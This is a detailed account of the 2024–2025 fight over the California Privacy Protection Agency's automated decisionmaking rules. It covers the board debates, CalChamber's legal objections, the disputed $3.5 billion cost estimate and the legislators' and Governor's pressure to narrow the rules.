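# Industry and political opposition to California's automated decisionmaking rules, 2024–2025

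## The agency, its mandate and the rules it proposed in November 2024

California's automated decisionmaking rules govern how businesses use software to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire, lend to or admit to a course. The California Privacy Protection Agency, the state's privacy regulator, calls this software automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). The agency formally proposed the rules on 22 November 2024. Business groups, 18 state legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom pressed it to narrow them. The agency's board adopted a much reduced version in July 2025, and businesses that use covered technology must comply from 1 January 2027.

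### The CCPA, Proposition 24 and the ADMT clause

The rules implement the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), which gave Californians the right to learn what personal information a business has collected about them, to demand its deletion, and to stop its sale. A "consumer" under the act is any resident of the state, so the law protects employees and job applicants as well as shoppers. The Legislature passed the act unanimously to replace a privacy initiative that had qualified for the ballot, according to *California Privacy Protection Agency*, a history and critique by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), one of the agency's most persistent opponents.

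Two years later the initiative's backers went to the voters after all. Proposition 24, proposed by Alastair Mactaggart, passed in November 2020. It amended the CCPA to add rights to correct personal information, to limit the use of sensitive information and to opt out of "sharing". The act defines sharing narrowly as passing information on for cross-context behavioral advertising, which targets people based on what they did on other companies' sites and apps.

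Proposition 24 also created the agency. The Governor, the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint its five board members. In 2022, it took over writing the CCPA's rules from the Attorney General. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), its official case for the proposal, counts 22 topics on which the agency must make rules.

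The act directs the agency to write regulations on "access and opt-out rights with respect to" businesses' use of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), including profiling. Under those regulations, businesses must answer access requests with meaningful information about the logic of the process and its likely outcome for the person. National Law Review's *California's Privacy Regulator Had Busy November* points out that the act does not define ADMT. It also leaves open whether a tool counts as ADMT when a human makes the final decision, which decisions are important enough to require an opt-out, and what exceptions a business may claim. The agency had to decide these questions, and most of the later fight was about its decisions.

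### How a California rulemaking runs

State agencies make rules under California's Administrative Procedure Act. Before the formal stage, an agency can gather comments and circulate drafts largely as it likes. If it expects an economic impact above $50 million, it must also prepare a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment, an economic analysis that the state Department of Finance reviews. A published notice then opens the formal stage, with at least 45 days of public comment. The agency revises the text in response, and each round of substantial changes brings at least another 15 days of comment. Once the text is settled, the board votes to adopt it. Within a year of the notice, the agency must send the adopted text and written answers to the comments to the Office of Administrative Law, which checks matters such as legal authority, necessity and clarity but does not judge whether the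 policy is wise.

Proposition 24 required the agency to adopt final rules by 1 July 2022. According to CalChamber, the agency opened its first formal rulemaking a week after that deadline, and the rules approved in March 2023 covered only eight of the fifteen required areas. Automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) was among the areas not yet covered.

Preliminary work on the package was slow. The agency invited comments in February 2023, according to Hutnik, Burstein and Schneider's *The California Privacy Protection Agency Advances Regulations* (2024). The board began discussing parts of the package that August, according to IAPP's *CPPA to initiate formal ADMT rulemaking process*. A first ADMT draft appeared in November 2023. In March 2024 the board voted three to two to move ahead with a revised text, and staff then worked on the economic analysis until August.

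### What the draft covered

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) fills 142 pages, partly because the agency put several sets of rules into one package. Alongside rules on ADMT and risk assessments, it proposed updates to the existing CCPA rules, annual cybersecurity audits, and a short article requiring insurers to follow the CCPA for any personal information that falls outside the state's Insurance Code. According to the agency's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), the audits would apply to businesses that make much of their money from selling or sharing personal information, and to those above the CCPA's revenue threshold that handle information on 250,000 people or households a year, or sensitive information on 50,000 people.

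The agency defined ADMT as computing technology that uses personal information to carry out a decision, to take the place of a human decisionmaker, or to "substantially facilitate" a human's decision. To substantially facilitate meant using the technology's output as "a key factor" in a human's decision. The agency gave the example of a score that a reviewer treats as a primary factor in deciding about someone. A recruiter who reads every application but relies heavily on a software ranking would therefore be using ADMT.

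The November 2023 draft was broader still, covering systems that "facilitate" a human decision, whether substantially or not, according to the text reproduced in WilmerHale's *California Privacy Protection Agency Publishes New Draft CPRA Cybersecurity and Automated Decisionmaking* (2023). Debevoise's *CPPA Proposed Rulemaking Package Part 2* (2025) judged even the later, narrower definition wider than other regulators', because it still included tools that assist people.

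Firewalls, spellcheckers, calculators, databases and spreadsheets fell outside the definition unless a business used them for one of the three listed purposes. In the agency's examples, a manager who uses a spreadsheet to total the evaluation scores that colleagues gave to junior employees is not using ADMT, but a business is using it if it runs a regression in a spreadsheet to find what its best managers have in common and then promotes the junior employees who match.

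The new duties applied to a business only if it used ADMT for a significant decision, for extensive profiling, or for training.

Under the proposed rules, a decision was significant if it gave or refused someone housing, education, healthcare, insurance, a loan or other financial service, employment or contract work, criminal justice (the agency's example was posting bail bonds), or essential goods or services such as groceries, medicine and fuel. A decision that resulted in "access to" any of these also counted. Employment included pay, bonuses, promotion and the allocation of work as well as hiring and firing, so a rideshare company that sets fares and assigns trips by algorithm would be making significant decisions about its drivers.

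The proposed rules covered extensive profiling even when it led to no decision. This meant systematic observation of workers, students and applicants, systematic observation of places open to the public (such as a grocery chain tracking shoppers' phones over Wi-Fi), and profiling for behavioral advertising. The agency's definition of behavioral advertising went beyond the cross-context advertising that Proposition 24 had singled out, and included targeting based on what people do within a business's own sites and apps. A retailer that used customers' browsing history in its own store to choose which advertisements to show them would need to offer an opt-out. The definition excluded advertising based only on the current visit, as long as the business built no profile from it.

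The proposed rules defined training as processing personal information to train automated decisionmaking technology capable of making significant decisions, establishing identity, identifying or profiling people by their physical or biological characteristics, or generating deepfakes. The definition applied even if the developer did not intend the technology for any of these uses.

### What businesses would have had to do

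Each use carried a slightly different set of duties.

| Use of ADMT | Notice before use | Opt-out | Access to an explanation | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant decision | Yes | Yes, unless the business offers a human appeal, needs the tool for security or safety, or has tested a hiring, admission, pay or work-allocation tool | Yes | Yes |
| Profiling of workers, students and applicants | Yes | Yes, unless the tool is for security or safety, or is a tested measure of performance | Yes | Yes |
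| Profiling in public places | Yes | Yes, unless for security or safety | Yes | Yes |
| Behavioral advertising | Yes | Yes, with no exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Yes, in shorter form | Yes, with no exceptions | No | Yes |

The notice had to reach people before the business ran their information through the tool. It had to state the specific purpose (a phrase like "to improve our services" was too general), explain the tool's logic and the main parameters behind its output, and describe any human's role.

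A business had to provide at least two ways to opt out, and a cookie banner alone would not qualify. If someone opted out after processing had begun, the business had 15 business days to stop. Under the human appeal exception, a business could use its tool for any significant decision without offering an opt-out if it let people appeal to a qualified reviewer with authority to overturn the result. To use the exceptions for hiring, admission, pay and work allocation, a business first had to evaluate the tool to make sure that it worked as intended and did not discriminate.

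The access right would require a business that had used the tool on someone to tell them, on request, what the output was, how the business had used it, and how the tool's logic and main parameters applied in their case. After certain adverse decisions, such as a dismissal, a pay cut or a refused loan, the business would have to tell the person about this right within 15 business days, without waiting for a request.

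The risk assessment requirement covered more than ADMT. A business would also have to assess the sale or sharing of personal information, most processing of sensitive information, and the training of artificial intelligence that could run generative models. Before starting any of these activities, it would have to weigh the risks to privacy against the benefits to itself, consumers and the public. It could not go ahead if the risks outweighed the benefits. The business would send the agency a shortened version of each assessment, and would have ten business days to produce the full document if the agency or the Attorney General asked for it.

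### The board meeting of 8 November 2024

The board had sent the package to formal rulemaking two weeks before publication, at a meeting in San Francisco. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Comment Session* (2024) records about two hours of public testimony. Chambers of commerce, advertisers and technology associations spoke against the draft. Unions, Consumer Reports and civil liberties groups also testified, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which supported the draft (EPIC, *CPPA Votes to Advance Draft Regulations on ADMTs, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity*, 2024).

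The most awkward critic was Mactaggart, a member of the agency's own board, who had opposed the draft at three earlier meetings and now criticised it at length. He called the definition of artificial intelligence "essentially all software", and thought the ADMT definition was no narrower once it included anything that substantially facilitates a human decision. He argued that a restaurant that takes bookings online would need a risk assessment, as would an estate agent sending out listing alerts, a college reminding an applicant about a missing transcript, or a chain store choosing its opening hours with Excel's Solver function, which dates from 1990. The agency, he said, would be overwhelmed by paperwork and have less time for enforcement. Proposition 24 required risk assessments for activities that pose a significant risk to privacy or security, and its drafters had deliberately not singled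 out particular technologies. Ashkan Soltani, who was the agency's executive director by 2024, had persuaded Mactaggart to take that approach when he was Mactaggart's consultant.

Some of these examples do not fit the draft rules well. Opening hours are not a decision about a consumer, and a restaurant table counts as a significant decision only if "essential goods or services" is read broadly enough to include it. Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, told the board that several of the examples it had heard would not be subject to the rules. The listing alerts and college reminders come closer, because the draft covered decisions that result in "access to" housing and education. Board member Vinhcent Le conceded that this wording was too broad. Mactaggart wanted to remove that wording, limit significant decisions to the denial of an essential service, and require no opt-out where a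 human is materially involved. He said that the ADMT clause came from Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Jennifer Urban, the chair, replied that, as she understood it, the drafters had removed "solely" from the California text, and that a business should not be able to escape the rules by pretending that a person was involved.

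Mactaggart was blunter about advertising, saying that letting people opt out of a company's advertisements to its own customers was "never, and is not the intention of the bill". He also warned that the draft would let people opt out of contextual advertisements, which match the page someone is reading, though the exclusion for advertising based on the current visit seems to address much of that concern. He was right that the draft's opt-out covered first-party advertising. Le explained that the aim was to protect people from predatory targeting, such as advertisements for loans or for-profit colleges, and a staff lawyer compared the opt-out to unsubscribing from an email list. Urban added that the statute requires opt-outs for profiling and defines profiling broadly, so the draft was already narrower than the statute because it covered only extensive profiling.

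Mactaggart was a critic of the data industry. At the same meeting, he attacked large technology companies' campaign against Assembly Bill 3048, which would have given people an easy opt-out in their browsers and phones, and compared those companies to tobacco firms.

Procedural concerns decided the vote. Several members agreed that the draft was too broad, but Laird explained that cutting anything before the formal stage would mean redoing the economic analysis, which put first-year costs at $3.5 billion, and spending another 60 to 90 days at the Department of Finance. After the notice, the board could make any changes it liked and would need only a short update. Jeffrey Worthe asked why business groups should expect a better hearing in six months than they had received so far. Drew Liebert, who had worked at the Legislature for 20 years, said he would support moving forward but reserved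 the right to vote against the final text. Mactaggart said he had been hearing the promise of later changes for a year, and proposed advancing the package without its articles on risk assessments and ADMT.

*Navigating California's Evolving Privacy Landscape* (Privacy World, 2024) reports that the board voted 4 to 1 to advance the entire proposal, with Mactaggart opposed.

The comment period opened on 22 November 2024. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Formal Public Comment Period for Draft ADMT Regulations Opens* (2024), it was to close on 14 January 2025, which was more time than the law required. The agency extended the deadline to 19 February after wildfires struck Los Angeles. It held public hearings on both the original and the extended closing dates.

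## What business groups argued, and the replies, to February 2025

CalChamber, whose members by its own count provide about a quarter of California's private-sector jobs, made the fullest objection. Its lawyers filed *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), a 32-page letter with a marked-up copy of the rules, on 18 February, the day before comments closed. CalChamber accepted the aim of protecting privacy but wanted the ADMT rules limited to software that makes a significant decision about a person, without human involvement, in a way that puts privacy at significant risk. It wanted to remove the rules on behavioral advertising, training and advance notice, and to give businesses 24 months to comply with the rest.

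On 13 January a coalition of business associations asked the California Privacy Protection Agency to withdraw the rules. One business commenter argued that AI rules belonged with the Legislature and the Newsom administration. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wanted the advertising rules to cover only ads based on activity across unrelated sites. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025), written in June about a revised draft, repeated the chamber's earlier arguments and warned of harm to growth, innovation and small businesses. The trade group TechNet and two think tanks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and TechFreedom, also opposed the draft.

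### Whether the agency had the authority

A California regulation is invalid if it goes beyond the statute that authorises it, and CalChamber argued that most of the ADMT rules did. Its main arguments depend on how to read the ADMT clause of Proposition 24, and no court has decided them.

CalChamber first objected that Proposition 24 never uses the term "artificial intelligence", yet the draft regulated AI separately from ADMT, such as by requiring risk assessments before a business trained certain models. The agency cited Assembly Bill 1008, a 2024 law clarifying that personal information can exist inside AI systems capable of outputting it. CalChamber replied that this law changed one definition and gave the agency no new power, and that the agency had cited it only after businesses complained. CalChamber's reply seems right, but the agency did not need AB 1008 to regulate AI that makes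 decisions. The ADMT clause does not specify a kind of software, so whether it covers a hiring model depends on what the model does. Whether the agency could require risk assessments for training a model depends on whether the training meets the statute's "significant risk" test.

CalChamber made the more ambitious argument that Californians have no separate right to opt out of ADMT. It read the clause's "opt-out rights" as the ones the act already grants, over the sale and sharing of personal information and the use of sensitive information. On that reading, the agency could only explain how those rights work when ADMT is involved. CalChamber noted that an ADMT opt-out appears nowhere else in the act, and said that voters would have created one explicitly if they had wanted it.

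The same silence can support the opposite conclusion. The older opt-outs already apply whatever software a business uses, so the clause would add little if it only restated them. The clause also covers profiling, which the act defines as automated processing to evaluate or predict things like a person's work performance, economic situation, health, interests or behavior. None of the older opt-outs specifically addresses profiling, and Urban, the agency's chair, had relied on this part of the clause in November. CalChamber's own proposal also fits poorly with its reading of the clause, because an opt-out from fully automated lending decisions, for example, could apply where a business had not sold or shared personal information or used sensitive information.

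CalChamber argued that, in the ordinary meaning of "automated", a decision is not automated if a person can overturn the result, and that a tool that only supports a decision does not make one. It gave the example of software that spots missing parts of a benefits application so that a case manager can ask for them. It also thought the agency had conceded the point by creating an exception for businesses that offer a human appeal.

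That exception gave businesses less than CalChamber suggested, because it removed only the opt-out and left the notice and access duties in place. A test based on whether someone *can* overturn a result would also exempt a business whose reviewers approve every score they see. EPIC (2025) made a related point about a later draft, citing research that people tend to over-rely on automated systems. Other privacy laws did support CalChamber's position, and it cited those of Connecticut, Colorado and the European Union. Proposition 24 calls for compatibility with other jurisdictions, but only to the extent that this advances privacy and helps businesses comply. As Urban had pointed out, its ADMT clause also omits the word "solely", which appears in the European rule.

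CalChamber's argument about training was stronger. The clause concerns a business's "use" of ADMT, and a business that trains a model on someone's records has not yet decided anything about that person. CalChamber added that an opt-out could make models worse, since regulators want developers to train on data that resembles the population, and the agency itself had warned that skewed data leads to discrimination. Opt-outs would skew the data only if the people who opted out differed from those who did not. CalChamber also objected to covering any technology "capable of" a listed use, because even a spreadsheet could be used for a significant decision.

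CalChamber also based its objection to advance notices on the statute's text, which provides for answers to access requests but not for notices before ADMT is used or after an adverse decision. In practice, though, people can hardly opt out of a tool that they do not know a business is using. CalChamber had a weaker textual argument against the required explanations, because the act itself requires "meaningful information about the logic" of the process. It argued instead that researchers disagree about whether anyone can explain complex models meaningfully, and asked the agency to wait.

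### Advertising and free speech

The draft's treatment of advertising was harder to reconcile with the statute. Proposition 24's definition of cross-context advertising excludes activity on a business's own site when the person is intentionally using that site. The draft's opt-out covered that activity under the term "behavioral advertising," which the California Privacy Protection Agency acknowledged the act does not define. CalChamber argued that someone who regularly buys pet products at a grocery store would expect offers for pet food. CCIA added in its comment letter that an advertisement makes no decision about anyone.

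The agency's best textual answer was again "profiling", which under the act includes evaluating a person's preferences and interests. On policy, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, the economic analysis written for the agency, cited research suggesting that targeted advertising tends to promote low-quality vendors, and thought that an opt-out would help people avoid personalised prices. These policy arguments support having such a rule, but they do not explain why voters would carefully limit a provision to cross-context advertising and then let a general clause elsewhere override that limit.

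CalChamber also objected to the opt-out on First Amendment grounds. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated limits on a company's use of information it holds as limits on speech. Even under the more lenient test for commercial speech, from *Central Hudson* (1980), a restriction must serve a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. CalChamber argued that using lawfully collected data to choose an advertisement causes no recognised harm, so no government interest could justify the opt-out.

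It objected to the notices and risk assessments as compelled speech, relying on *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). In that case, a federal appeals court held that California's requirement that social media companies report on how they moderate content had to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The comparison with ADMT notices looks weak, because a notice mostly describes how a product works, while a moderation report reveals a platform's views about controversial speech. Risk assessments are a closer match, because a business has to give its opinion on whether its practices do more harm than good.

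### The bills that failed

CalChamber's remaining complaint was that five unelected board members were adopting by regulation what elected representatives had dropped. Assembly Bill 2930, introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required impact assessments for ADMT used in consequential decisions. It failed in 2024, as a bill on workplace technology had in 2022. CalChamber wrote that legislators had removed the agency's authority to oversee AB 2930, but its footnote describes a narrower change, an amendment that deleted a requirement for state bodies to send reports to the agency.

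The complaint is weak as a legal argument. In 2020, voters told the agency to write ADMT rules, and the failure of later bills neither cancels that instruction nor does much to settle how far it goes. The complaint was stronger politically, because Newsom and the Legislature were still working out their own approach to AI.

### Where the $3.5 billion came from

Opponents took most of their cost figures from the agency's own impact assessment. Its economists, Behnke and colleagues at a Berkeley consultancy and California State University, Sacramento, estimated that the CCPA covered 52,326 California businesses. They counted only costs beyond those of existing law and calculated them mainly by multiplying hours of work by hourly wages.

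| Part of the package | First-year cost | Share of total | Cost in each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.05 billion | 59% | $308–615 million |
| ADMT rules | $835 million | 24% | $125–250 million |
| Updates to existing CCPA rules | $369 million | 11% | None estimated |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | 6% | $31–62 million |
| Total | $3.5 billion | 100% | $464–927 million |

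The ADMT rules therefore accounted for about a quarter of the first-year cost. Including all risk assessments, even those unrelated to ADMT, raises the share to 30%. Cybersecurity audits made up most of the cost.

CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) gave the $3.5 billion total without a breakdown and went on to discuss the damage to AI innovation. CalChamber (2025) repeated the total in February. Both notices mentioned the audits, but neither indicated that they made up most of the cost. CalChamber had the breakdown because Genest and Williams (2024), of Capitol Matrix Consulting, had included it in *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a critique they wrote for CalChamber.

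The $835 million is a rough estimate. Behnke and colleagues assumed, based on their own understanding of the rules, that each business would need 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time, costing about $22,000 to $33,000. They did not know how many businesses used ADMT in the ways covered, so they averaged three scenarios in which a quarter, half, or all of the 52,326 businesses did. The cost ranges from $358 million to $1.43 billion across those scenarios. With the other costs held at their central values, ADMT would account for 12% to 35% of the total.

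Commenters also quoted totals that appear to conflict. The assessment puts the average annual cost over ten years at $1.0 billion, while CalChamber gave $1.08 billion. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) confusingly labels the $1.0 billion "ongoing". Its yearly figures are $3.5 billion in 2027, $900 million in both 2028 and 2029, and $800 million in 2030, so the average must include the higher first-year cost.

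Behnke and colleagues estimated that California would have 98,000 fewer jobs in 2027 with the rules than without them, a difference of less than half a percent. CalChamber and the business letter in the comment file instead cited a loss of 126,000. Genest and Williams reported this as the assessment's peak loss, in 2030, followed by a gain of 241,000 jobs by 2036. The 98,000 and 126,000 figures are for different years, but a peak in 2030 is hard to reconcile with Behnke and colleagues' description of the first year as by far the most adverse.

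### The error in the projected benefits

The assessment estimated that benefits would rise from $1.5 billion in 2027 to $66.3 billion in 2036. All of these benefits came from reduced cybercrime, which Behnke and colleagues credited to the audits and risk assessments. They expected the ADMT rules to reduce discrimination and give people more control over their information, but had no data to put a dollar value on either. The $66.3 billion is therefore not evidence for the ADMT rules, and the $3.5 billion is a poor measure of their cost.

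Behnke and colleagues started their calculation with the California losses from seven kinds of cybercrime reported to the FBI, and projected that these would reach $105.2 billion in 2036. They multiplied that figure by five, because only about a fifth of one ransomware group's victims had reported the crime. They then assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the losses.

Genest and Williams found a mistake in the projection. Behnke and colleagues calculated average growth rates by dividing total growth between 2016 and 2023 by the number of years, but then compounded those rates to project future losses. Losses from corporate data breaches, for example, had grown about 6.3-fold. Dividing that growth by eight years gives 66% a year, but compounding 66% over the seven annual steps from 2016 to 2023 would produce a 35-fold increase. The compound rate that matches the actual growth is 30%.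 With corrected rates for all seven crimes, projected losses in 2036 fall from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

The mistake is visible in the growth formula printed in the assessment, but correcting it still leaves a net benefit in 2036. Putting $9.2 billion through the remaining steps gives benefits of about $5.8 billion that year. Removing the multiplier of five, which Genest and Williams also disputed, reduces the benefits to about $1.2 billion, compared with direct costs of roughly $0.5 billion.

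The 12.6% figure, which matters more, comes from an IBM survey that found data breaches cost that much more than average at organisations with high levels of noncompliance with regulations. The survey compared existing firms, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a state required a new audit. The academic evidence was also weak. Genest and Williams pointed out that one study cited in the assessment had not directly measured the effect of audit quality, and that another had found no evidence that strong auditing led to fewer successful attacks. If the audits prevent little cybercrime, most of the quantified benefits disappear however growth is calculated. The forecast recovery in jobs and investment would also be weaker, because Behnke and colleagues attributed it to savings from reduced cybercrime.

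Genest and Williams also argued that the assessment's cost estimates were too low. Its hourly wages left out health insurance, pensions and other employment costs, which they thought would add more than $1 billion. It excluded out-of-state companies that sell to Californians. It also treated the ADMT opt-out largely as a programming job, and left out the cost of the separate, non-automated process that a business would have to run for everyone who opted out. This last cost is the most directly related to ADMT, and could be large for a business that makes many decisions.

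They also noticed an inconsistency between the cost and benefit estimates. Behnke and colleagues assumed that the ban on processing whose risks outweighed its benefits would cost businesses nothing in lost activity, because laws against unfair practices already prohibited such processing. Yet when estimating benefits, they credited the new assessments and audits with large changes in how businesses behave.

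CalChamber went further, concluding that job and state revenue losses would be at least double the agency's estimate. But much of the extra cost behind this claim would fall on out-of-state companies, and there is little reason to think their compliance spending would eliminate California jobs at the same rate as spending by California firms.

### Innovation and the threat to leave California

The largest figure in the dispute concerned innovation. Genest and Williams took a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could raise global output by 7%, and calculated that the same increase in California would be worth $400 billion a year by 2036. They argued that rules stifling even a small fraction of ADMT adoption would cost tens of billions a year. But they gave no evidence of how much adoption the rules would stifle, and the Goldman Sachs estimate was for generative AI, while much of the draft covered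 tools such as hiring software and credit scoring.

They also said that the assessment had failed to address incentives for innovation, which state law requires it to do. The assessment has a one-paragraph section on the subject, in which Behnke and colleagues suggest that firms would develop new products to make up for lost business. Neither side had data on the effect.

Evidence that companies would leave was even weaker. Genest and Williams wrote that out-of-state sellers would face pressure to withdraw from the California market, but left open how many would. 3 Imports LLC, a virtual-assistant business, said in a letter in the California Privacy Protection Agency's file that it no longer operated in California because of "stringent regulations", but the letter is dated 10 December 2024, before any of the proposed rules were in force. The rules would also cover out-of-state companies that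 met the CCPA's thresholds and did business in California, so a company that moved its headquarters to another state would still have to give up its Californian customers to avoid them.

Behnke and colleagues modelled "leakage" (business that goes to competitors in other states when compliance raises costs at home) but not relocation. They found that leakage was modest, with revenue in the sectors they examined falling by an average of less than 0.1% a year.

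Their forecast for investment was much worse. They expected lower profits to lead firms to invest $31 billion less in California in 2027 than they would without the rules. This supported opponents' case better than the stories of businesses leaving did, but the forecast covered the whole package, and about three-quarters of the direct costs behind it came from parts other than the ADMT rules.

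## Legislators, the board's retreat and the Governor's letter, February to April 2025

On 19 February 2025, the last day for comments, 18 state legislators asked the agency to redraft its rules. On 4 April the board told staff to narrow them. Newsom's public letter urging restraint followed on 23 April.

### The legislators' letter

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat, was the lead signatory of the two-page letter, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025). Fourteen signatories sat in the Assembly (11 Democrats and three Republicans) and four in the Senate (three Democrats and one Republican). The 18 signatories made up 15% of the Legislature.

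The legislators wrote that the agency had no authority to regulate any AI, because Proposition 24 does not mention AI and the Legislature had not granted that power. They also asked the agency to narrow the ADMT rules to the specific issue named in the statute. In doing so, they conceded that the agency had to write some ADMT rules, and many of the tools those rules would cover use AI.

Much of the letter was about who should make AI policy. The legislators listed the subjects of the AI bills they had passed in 2024, noted that Newsom had signed almost 20 of them, and quoted his veto message on SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models. They also rebuked board member Drew Liebert for suggesting, as they put it, that the Legislature was incapable of legislating adequately on AI.

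The legislators cited first-year costs of $3.5 billion, 98,000 initial job losses, and "ongoing costs of $1.0 billion annually for the next 10 years". The last figure is an average that includes the first year, so the ten-year total is about $10 billion, not the $13.5 billion that the letter's wording implies. A speaker for the Bay Area Council, an employers' group, told the board in April that compliance would cost more than $14 billion over ten years. Adding the first-year cost to ten years at CalChamber's annual figure of $1.08 billion gives about the same total. The legislators also warned that the rules could worsen a possible $2 billion state deficit, but did not estimate the effect on the budget.

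*California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (Bloomberg Law, 14 March 2025) reported that CalChamber had drafted the letter. Irwin confirmed this, but CalChamber declined to say whether it had played a role. A coalition of business groups representing companies such as Meta had also urged lawmakers to press the agency.

In its own comment, filed a day before the legislators' letter, CalChamber also accused the agency of encroaching on the work of the Legislature and the Governor. The two documents should not count as independent judgments. The letter still mattered politically because members of both parties signed it.

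### The board meeting of 4 April

Staff published a redraft on 24 March, along with options for larger changes, according to Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Board Weighs Automated Decision Rules Next Week* (2025). Privacy World's *The Future for California's Latest Generation of Privacy Regulations Is Uncertain* (2025) noted that the redraft delayed compliance dates but otherwise changed little of substance.

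The agency's transcript, *California Privacy Protection Agency Board Public Meeting* (2025), records that Philip Laird, the general counsel, reported 630 comment submissions totalling 1,664 pages. About 430 came from a consumer letter-writing campaign in favor of the draft, about 165 from industry, and 13 from civil society groups. Jennifer Urban, the chair, cautioned against counting comments because one represented 56 labor, consumer and civil liberties groups.

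The four members who took part were Urban, Liebert, Jeffrey Worthe and Alastair Mactaggart. Brandie Nonnecke, who had recently joined the board, was absent. Tom Kemp had been executive director for two days.

Mactaggart began by warning that the agency would be "sued repeatedly and by many parties" if it passed the rules. He had found six likely claims in the comments. Four were the familiar objections to the advertising rules and the objections that risk assessments and advance notices were compelled speech. The other two were that the audit rules were more prescriptive than the statute allowed, and that such extensive ADMT rules would be an unconstitutional delegation of power because the statute mentioned ADMT so briefly.

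The delegation claim is probably the weakest, because California courts generally uphold a delegation if the statute settles the basic policy. Mactaggart found the comments credible taken together, because many leading law firms had independently made similar points.

He moved that the agency pause its work on ADMT, risk assessments and audits while staff reported on the legal risks and on cheaper ways to run the audits. He accused the agency of regulating AI "through the back door of privacy" while legislators were considering dozens of AI bills, and said this would help people in Washington who wanted federal law to override California's.

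He also admitted that Proposition 24's drafters had deliberately left out the European rule's word "solely" because they "didn't want that huge loophole". He said he now wished they had kept it. A drafter's later recollection carries little weight in court, but this one supports Urban's account in November and weakens CalChamber's argument that the clause applies only to fully automated decisions.

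Worthe went further and proposed removing ADMT from the package for now. He doubted that a measure passed in 2020 could have been meant to regulate AI, and thought it would be easier to tighten rules later than to loosen them. Urban replied that the statute requires ADMT rules, so dropping them would create a new legal risk. She and Laird also objected to the suggestion that staff had neglected the legal questions. Staff had repeatedly given the board confidential advice on them. The members agreed to work through staff's options before returning to the motion.

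| Issue | Main options for change | Direction to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADMT | Add tools that merely assist people; exclude tools with meaningful human involvement; or cover only fully automated decisions | Exclude tools with meaningful human involvement |
| Significant decisions | Delete "access to", insurance, criminal justice, work allocation, or essential goods and services | Delete all but work allocation, and study that further |
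| Behavioral advertising | Remove | Remove |
| Profiling at work, in education and in public places | Remove | Return with examples |
| Training | Require knowledge of the intended use, or remove | Cover only actual, planned or permitted uses |
| Risk assessment filings | Replace abridged assessments with a short annual summary | Accept the summary |

The new approach to human involvement drew on Colorado's rules and European guidance. Laird said it would leave the Legislature room to regulate more kinds of tools. Urban preferred it to a "solely automated" test because of a case she had read about, in which a doctor at a health insurer had signed off on 60,000 claims decisions in a month by ticking boxes.

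Swati Chintala of TechEquity, a group that campaigns on technology's economic effects, argued against the new approach by citing what appears to be the same case. She said the insurer's doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, and that a business could present that as human involvement. Staff meant to require more than token review, so 1.2 seconds should not be enough. But a business with qualifying human involvement would be exempt from all the ADMT duties, including notice and access. A person refused a job or a loan would then have little way of learning how carefully anyone had reviewed the software's output.

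The members disagreed most about work allocation. Mactaggart cited a commenter's count of 660 million work assignments in California in a year, and pointed out that everyone passed over for a task would also have been the subject of a decision. He did not think a privacy law should govern how Uber matches drivers to trips. Urban raised the example of gig workers whom a platform drops without explaining what information it used. That example concerns termination, which staff had not proposed to delete. Liebert wanted to keep the employment provisions in the text for now and hear more.

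The phrase "access to" was easier to settle. Mactaggart feared it could let someone who never saw a hospital's advertisement or a grocery coupon claim to have been denied an opportunity. Staff agreed to delete the phrase and to make clear that showing an advertisement is not a significant decision.

Staff recommended dropping behavioral advertising from the rules to simplify implementation. Businesses that sold or shared personal information would still have to offer an opt-out and assess the risks. Mactaggart admitted he had supported the provision because he had confused it with cross-context advertising, which the statute regulates. Urban agreed to the cut but insisted the agency had the authority to regulate behavioral advertising and was choosing not to use it yet.

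Worthe objected to training rules that covered technology merely because it was "capable of" a listed use, and compared this to ticketing someone for owning a fast car. He also wanted to remove the term "artificial intelligence". The transcript shows that board members removed the separate provision on AI models from the risk assessment rules but kept a narrower version of the training rules for ADMT. Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) described a larger change, reporting that the board had eliminated restrictions on using personal data for AI training.

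Urban thought profiling in workplaces and schools could be "profoundly important" and asked for examples before deciding. Mactaggart thought workers should know about devices such as speed monitors in trucks but should not be able to opt out of them.

Worthe worried about costs throughout and would not pass rules without knowing what an individual business would pay. He asked for figures from Colorado, but staff said the state had been unable to estimate the cost of its own risk assessments. Urban noted that the largest cost, the cybersecurity audits, came mainly from the statute's requirement to hold them every year. The legislators who had complained about the $3.5 billion were therefore better placed than the agency to reduce much of it. Liebert suggested asking the Legislature to reconsider the requirement. Mactaggart thought savings were possible without a new law, because the statute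 allows the audits to vary with a business's size and complexity.

Mactaggart returned to his motion at the end of the discussion. Liebert feared that a public report on legal weaknesses would give opponents a "blueprint" for suing. Laird asked whether the board wanted the options with the least litigation risk, whatever the effect on policy. Urban did not, and said that the conversation itself was "inviting litigation" and that the agency could not avoid every frivolous suit. Mactaggart answered that he had little appetite for being sued and wanted the agency to spend its time enforcing the rest of the law. The board never voted on the motion. Staff promised confidential legal advice on the revised text, and the rulemaking continued.

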